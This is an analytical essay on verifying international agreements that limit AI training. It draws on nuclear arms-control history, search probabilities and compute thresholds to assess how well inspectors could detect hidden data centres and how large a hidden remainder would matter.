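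Whistleblowers can report what satellites miss, but they may do so late and suffer severely for it. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The Soviet Union had been bound since 1975 by a treaty banning biological weapons, but in 1989 the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a Soviet programme to develop them that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspected such a programme but badly underestimated it. A single insider can therefore expose an enormous secret, though a police state can hide it for well over a decade first.

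### Searching a region chosen by lot

Around 1960 Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a method that needs no leads. A country would divide its territory into zones and declare the weapons in each. After the declaration, the other side would choose a zone, by lot or at its own discretion. Inspectors would seal off the zone, search all of it and compare what they found with the declaration. More zones would open as disarmament went on, until inspectors had access to the whole country. The United States included a version of this in its 1962 disarmament proposal, but no major arms treaty has used it.

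Suppose the army with the barn divides its country into ten zones, and inspectors draw some of them at random. If they never overlook a barn in a zone they search, their chance of finding at least one is:

| Zones that contain a hidden barn | Inspectors search 1 zone | 3 zones | 5 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 78% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | 99.6% |

The formula for dummies among declared shells also applies here, with zones in place of shells. Unlike a random sample of the declared shells, a random sample of the territory has a chance of revealing the barn, because the barn must be somewhere in the territory.

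If the army wants to avoid being caught at all, it does best to put all 100 shells in one barn. If it splits them among five barns in five zones, inspectors who search three zones will almost certainly find some shells, but only 30 on average. With one barn, the average is also 30, but inspectors find either all 100 shells or none.

The method has some political advantages. Nobody has to accuse anyone or reveal a source, and the country exposes only part of its defences at a time. But a full search of a tenth of China would cover nearly a million square kilometres. Dividing the country into a hundred zones instead would make each search cheaper, but a single draw would have only a 1% chance of picking the right zone. Inspectors could also miss a barn in a zone they searched. If they had an 80% chance of spotting it, the 30% in the table would fall to 24%.

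### What an empty search is worth

When a search for a hidden site finds nothing, an inspector should become less suspicious, but how much less depends on how likely the search was to find a real site. Suppose she first thought there was a 20% chance that a country had one. Of 100 such countries, 20 would have a hidden site. A search that finds half of real sites would expose 10 of them and find nothing in the other 90 countries. Ten of those 90 would still have a site, so the chance of a hidden site after an empty search is 10 out of 90, or about 11%. A search that finds 90% of real sites would expose 18 and miss 2, so the chance would fall to 2 out of 82, or about 2.4%.

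This is Bayes' rule. If p is the inspector's belief before the search and s is the chance that the search would find a real site, her belief afterwards should be

p × (1 − s) / [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Two people can accept the same search result and still disagree, because they started with different beliefs:

| Belief before the search | After a search that would find 50% of real sites | After a search that would find 90% |
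|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 43% | 13% |

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If inspectors think there is a 20% chance of a hidden site, and two independent searches that each find half of all real sites turn up nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. But a satellite can't see through a mountain, so photographing the mountain again adds no evidence about whether a site is inside.

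A determined sceptic can also explain away any failed search by assuming that the other side hid its weapons too well to be found. This sets s to zero in the formula, so the failed search does not reduce the suspicion. Before the 2003 war, some people treated the inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq in much this way. The assumption is sometimes right, but anyone who makes it should say what kind of search would change their mind.

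Sohn's method has the advantage that inspectors can calculate much of s in advance. In the example with three zones and an 80% chance of spotting the barn, s is 24%, and an empty search would lower a 20% suspicion only to 16%. Nobody has a comparable figure for searches that follow leads.

### Looking for the cooling plant

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Koopmanschap and Barten used this to estimate the smallest undeclared site that inspectors could recognise by satellite.

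| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Electricity use | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary outdoor cooling units | Many commercial buildings |

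The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Its chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The smallest site fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing outside that would draw an analyst's attention.

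The claim that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests largely on one image classifier, a program that judges whether satellite pictures show data centres. Joshua Clymer published it in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are too few to show how large a site must be for the classifier to recognise it. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many larger sites the classifier recognised. If it recognised 10 out of 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). If it recognised 30 out of 30, the lower bound would be about 90%.

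A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 5,000 false leads in a search of five million buildings. Inspectors would need other evidence to decide which ones to visit, and other governments would soon lose patience if many accusations proved wrong.

Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers study known American sites with satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute", as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, 100 MW would power about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public researchers may therefore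 miss sites far above the classifier's limit, even in an open country where nobody is hiding them from inspectors.

### When the owner is hiding it

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for satellites assume that nobody has disguised the site. They think inspectors can't rule out disguised sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call the effect of deliberate concealment very uncertain and say they have not studied it enough. They also note that their 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

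A government could put its chips in a mine or in an old factory that already had cooling towers. It could carry the heat away in water, as Syria did with its reactor. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a rich state could hide a large training site on the seabed, but that an underground site or a disguised industrial building would be much easier to build and maintain.

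A state could also divide its hidden chips among many small sites and link them. This reduces what a satellite can see at each site but gives inspectors more sites to find. If the state spread 100,000 H100-equivalents over 100 sites and each had an independent 1% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If each had a 5% chance, they would almost certainly find one. They would then know that the declaration was false, but they might have found only a hundredth of the hidden chips.

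Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to "hoping to detect secret data centers". They also want inspectors to monitor data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Inspectors would still have to search for chips sold before the tracking started.

### Staff, suppliers and power companies

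Builders, electricians and guards at a hidden data centre may know things that no satellite can show, and any of them could report it. Suppose 500 people know about a site and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 39% in the first year and 78% over three years. If only 20 people know, the chance over three years is about 6%. Small sites, which fewer people are likely to know about, are therefore harder to detect through human reports as well as from the air.

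Assuming that workers decide independently whether to talk overstates the inspectors' chances. A government would choose loyal staff, tell most of them little and punish the first person who talked, which would make the others less likely to do so. If every worker believed that the site was a lawful military project, a larger workforce would hardly raise the chance that someone reported it.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on such people. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because both have strong precedent. Baker and colleagues are less sure, but still rank both above satellite images, which they treat only as a supplement. The more cautious view fits the history better, given how long the Soviet secret lasted.

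A large construction programme involves many suppliers, who might notice an order for transformers or chillers that matches no declared site. The commercial intelligence firm Strider (2025) counted 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. But those organisations were mostly building sites that nobody was trying to hide. A covert project could use fewer suppliers and order its equipment in the name of a steelworks.

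Power companies would see a steady 10 MW load, day and night, but other customers produce the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, plus smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. A 0.1 MW site would not stand out among millions of ordinary American businesses. Power records are most useful when combined with satellite images, because a building disguised as a warehouse may use far too much electricity for one.

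However, a government hiding a site would probably not let its power companies share honest records with a rival. It could also avoid the grid by generating electricity on site. Inspectors might then look for gas pipelines or fuel deliveries, which are harder to hide than a database entry.

Intelligence agencies could combine all this evidence without the other government's consent, but little public information exists on how well this would work. The American think tank IFP recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI computing on their own. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and differing intuitions among the team's members. A reader's comment under the post quotes the group's estimate that if China began a year before an agreement, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's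 AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The United States might still have ambiguous evidence, as it did about the mountain at Kumchang-ri.

A government could replace some of this guesswork with a trial by hiding a 10 MW site on its own territory and asking an independent team to find it. The site wouldn't need chips, because electric heaters would draw the same power and give off the same heat. But the trial wouldn't show whether staff would report a real violation, because the staff at the test site would have no violation to report.

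## How large a hidden remainder would matter?

Searches and records can limit how much a government might be hiding, but they can't prove that it is hiding nothing. Other governments have to decide how large a hidden remainder they could tolerate, which depends on what the hidden items could do and how fast those governments could react.

### The violations that count

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. A week later, in *Beyond the Summit* (Nitze, 1987), Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, set out the standard by which he wanted the Senate to judge the treaty. He argued that inspectors needed to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time for the United States to respond, but he did not claim that they would find every hidden missile.

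Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere, since Washington had given up on "anytime anywhere" inspections. But he thought a hidden force would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test the missiles, train crews or maintain bases for them without being noticed.

Seymour Melman, who edited an early study of inspection for disarmament, had also thought that flawless inspection was neither possible nor necessary. Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI in 1985, criticised the stricter view that a treaty is like a commercial contract and every breach is equally serious. He thought this standard worsened political tensions and could not survive them.

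Critics replied that this excused cheating. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) rejected the assumption that secret violations bring only insignificant gains. He pointed to a new Soviet long-range missile and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence had missed for about 18 months. (The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar broke a treaty.) Dewey also warned that Moscow might reveal hidden weapons during a crisis.

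The objection is strongest when a government uses the standard to decide whether to complain. If it ignores small violations, its rival learns how much it can get away with. But a government can design its inspections to catch large violations and still protest every small one it finds.

A government also needs a fair idea of how much its rival might be hiding. A February 1988 article in the New York City Tribune, which the CIA filed with Nitze's speech, described a Pentagon dispute over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union might be hiding beyond the 650 it had declared. According to the paper's unnamed sources, the defense secretary asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his own estimate.

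### Ten warheads against 1,500, and against none

A hidden force of a given size matters more when everyone else has fewer weapons. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who advised President Eisenhower, argued in a chapter of Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that if both sides keep fairly large missile forces, they need less assurance that nobody has a small secret force than they would under a total ban.

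Ten hidden warheads matter more when a treaty's limit is lower. If a treaty allows two countries 1,500 warheads each, a country that hides ten more has 1,510, or 0.7% more than its rival, and an attack would still bring ruinous retaliation. If the treaty allows none, the country that hides ten is the only one of the two with nuclear weapons.

Hidden warheads can become dangerous well before the permitted number falls to zero. The Time magazine essay *A New Approach to Arms Control* suggests that an attacker would want at least two warheads for each target, in case some failed or missed. Ten hidden warheads could then destroy five missile bases. A rival with 200 bases would lose 2.5% of them, but a rival that had cut its force to five bases could lose them all. The essay concludes that each side should be allowed a force large enough that only a violation too big to hide could overwhelm it.

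The number of warheads that inspectors could miss doesn't shrink along with the arsenals. If inspectors can't rule out 50 hidden warheads, the possible hidden stock equals about 3% of a permitted force of 1,500, but half of a permitted force of 100. Fetter (1996) therefore argued in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states should start declaring their warheads and materials while stockpiles were still large.

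Wiesner thought that more extensive inspections would let both sides safely cut their missiles further. He suggested that they first reduce them to a level that would still deter an attack. This might ease the disagreement between Soviet officials, who feared widespread inspection while weapons remained, and Western officials, who feared a hidden Soviet force.

### What use are ten hidden bombs?

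Fetter thought it very unlikely that inspectors could ever prove that Russia or China had not kept a dozen bombs. Several would fit in an ordinary delivery truck, and a few trained people could look after them in a basement. Nitze's argument about missiles applies poorly to bombs, because a government can keep a bomb usable without test launches and deliver it by civilian aircraft or ship.

Even so, a handful of hidden bombs may bring little usable advantage. To threaten anyone with them, a state has to reveal them, and its rivals may then rearm. If rearming took six months, the state would have a short monopoly and then face a hostile, nuclear-armed world. Fetter thought states would have little incentive to cheat if others could rebuild quickly, had very good defences or were firmly committed to punishing a violator. He acknowledged that none of these conditions existed in 1996 and declined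 to say whether one illegal weapon or a hundred would be significant.

This reply is more convincing about blackmail than about acts of desperation. A government about to lose a war may not care what its rivals can build in six months, and ten bombs could destroy ten cities. If states keep the means to make weapons quickly so that they can threaten to rearm, inspectors will also find it harder to verify that nobody has made any.

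Years without the discovery of hidden weapons may reassure people. The Stimson Center (2010), an American think tank, expected states to gain adequate confidence over time, even though they could not be certain at the start. Fetter was more doubtful, because a dozen well-hidden bombs may be almost as hard to find in the tenth year as in the first. He expected the old suspicions to return whenever relations worsened.

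### Hidden chips and four proposed limits

How much a hidden remainder of AI chips would matter depends heavily on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in those by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues.

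Suppose again that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 40% of an H100's top speed of about 10^15, since chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so N chips can perform

N × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ N × 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

in a year. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would need to reach each limit:

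| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 792 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Within a year, a site with 100 chips could break only the lowest of the four limits, and a site with 10,000 could break the two lowest. A site with 100,000 could break all four, and that is less than a sixth of the number of chips that smugglers are thought to have taken into China. Breaking a limit of 10^27 within a year would take about 79,000 chips. Satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips, some of which could break the two lowest limits.

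Miotti and colleagues would also limit a site's speed to 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. At full speed, 10,000 H100s reach the first limit and 100,000 reach the second, so a slightly larger site would break the rule before training anything.

Nitze's standard also requires enough time to respond. If inspectors found a site on the day its training run began, and governments then needed 90 days to stop it, a site with more than about 320 chips would exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP before the run was stopped. The number of chips would be about 3,200 for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 320,000 for 10^27 FLOP. If inspectors found the site later, a smaller one could also exceed the limit.

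The deadline for finding a hidden stock matters more for AI training than for most weapons. Inspectors who find hidden shells a year late can still destroy them, but a finished model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Barnett notes that nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A model that needed 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a few.

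The 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would let people keep unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which seems a reasonable match for their limit. But 100 groups with 16 each could reach it in 18 days if they worked together without losing efficiency, and each group's hardware would be lawful on its own. Barnett considers such distributed training one of the main ways to evade an agreement.

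Breaking a limit is not always a significant violation. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A hidden site that took ten months to pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP with the same methods would probably produce a weaker model than R1, which anyone can download.

Wiesner's argument applies only partly to AI. If governments mainly fear that a rival will gain an advantage, a high limit makes a small hidden site less important, because everyone else can lawfully train powerful models too. Scher and colleagues mainly fear a system that nobody can control, and lawful models elsewhere would not make such a system safe. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. But a low limit is harder to verify than a high one, because much smaller sites can break it.

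### Better algorithms and older chips

The table also assumes that a given amount of computation always produces an equally capable model, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which compounds to a factor of 9 to 3,600 over two years.

The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a hidden site would need, training for one year, to match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. The middle rate is only an illustration.

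| When the run starts | Improving 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 79,000 | 79,000 | 79,000 |
| In 1 year | 26,000 | 7,900 | 1,300 |
| In 2 years | 8,800 | 790 | 22 |
| In 3 years | 2,900 | 79 | Less than 1 |

Even at the slowest rate, the site would shrink below 10,000 chips within two years. The fastest rate seems unlikely to last three years, and past rates come from a period when researchers could experiment freely on large clusters. Both Barnett and Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms, partly to keep the limits useful. If progress continued anyway, governments would have to lower the limits, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

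Hidden chips also wear out, but probably too slowly to help much. If 5% failed each year (an invented rate) and the owner could not replace them, a site with 10,000 chips would still have about 8,600 after three years. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year, those chips could then do the work of about 230,000 chips using today's methods.

Sending all new chips to monitored sites would help more, because the hidden stock could no longer grow. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and less than 0.2% of the 54 million projected for the end of 2026. But the falling share offers other countries little protection as long as the agreement stops them from using their monitored chips to catch up.

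Monitored chips also make a much faster breakout possible than hidden ones. A government that expelled inspectors from a site with a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, whereas a hidden site with 10,000 would need almost eight years. Other governments would know at once but have only a month to act. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that an operator can shut down a whole facility by cutting its power. This could stop a company that broke the rules, but not a government that had taken over the building.

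### What happens after a discovery?

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article on arms control titled "After Detection—What?" Dewey cited it in 1987 while complaining that the US government was still arguing over how to respond to Soviet violations it had already detected. Wiesner had also listed a plan for responding to violations among the essential parts of an arms-control system.

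The INF Treaty, which Nitze had defended as verifiable, later ran into this problem. American officials raised concerns about Russia's compliance from 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia denied any violation, and meetings between the two countries made little progress. The United States eventually told Russia which cruise missile it meant, but by 2018 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy it. In the years between detecting the violation and leaving the treaty in 2019, the United States found no response that made Russia stop.

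Proposals for AI cover responses in less detail than detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what the response should be. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions and visa bans, and propose that governments disrupt dangerous AI development if necessary. Barnett thinks extreme cases might require military force. He acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it, but thinks those worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably follow through.

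That may be too optimistic where the violator is a major power. The proposed agreement would depend on the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a hidden data centre in either country could start a nuclear war. Neither government is likely to believe a threat to do so, which makes the threat unlikely to deter them.

Governments could instead agree on responses of different severity before anyone is accused. A university with 100 undeclared chips might have to explain why it had them and hand them over. If inspectors found 100,000 undeclared chips under government control, the other parties might first demand that the site shut down within days and then impose sanctions. They could also threaten to resume their own training, much as nuclear states might threaten to rearm. That could deter a government that wants an advantage over its rivals, but if the danger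 is a system nobody can control, carrying out the threat would increase that danger.
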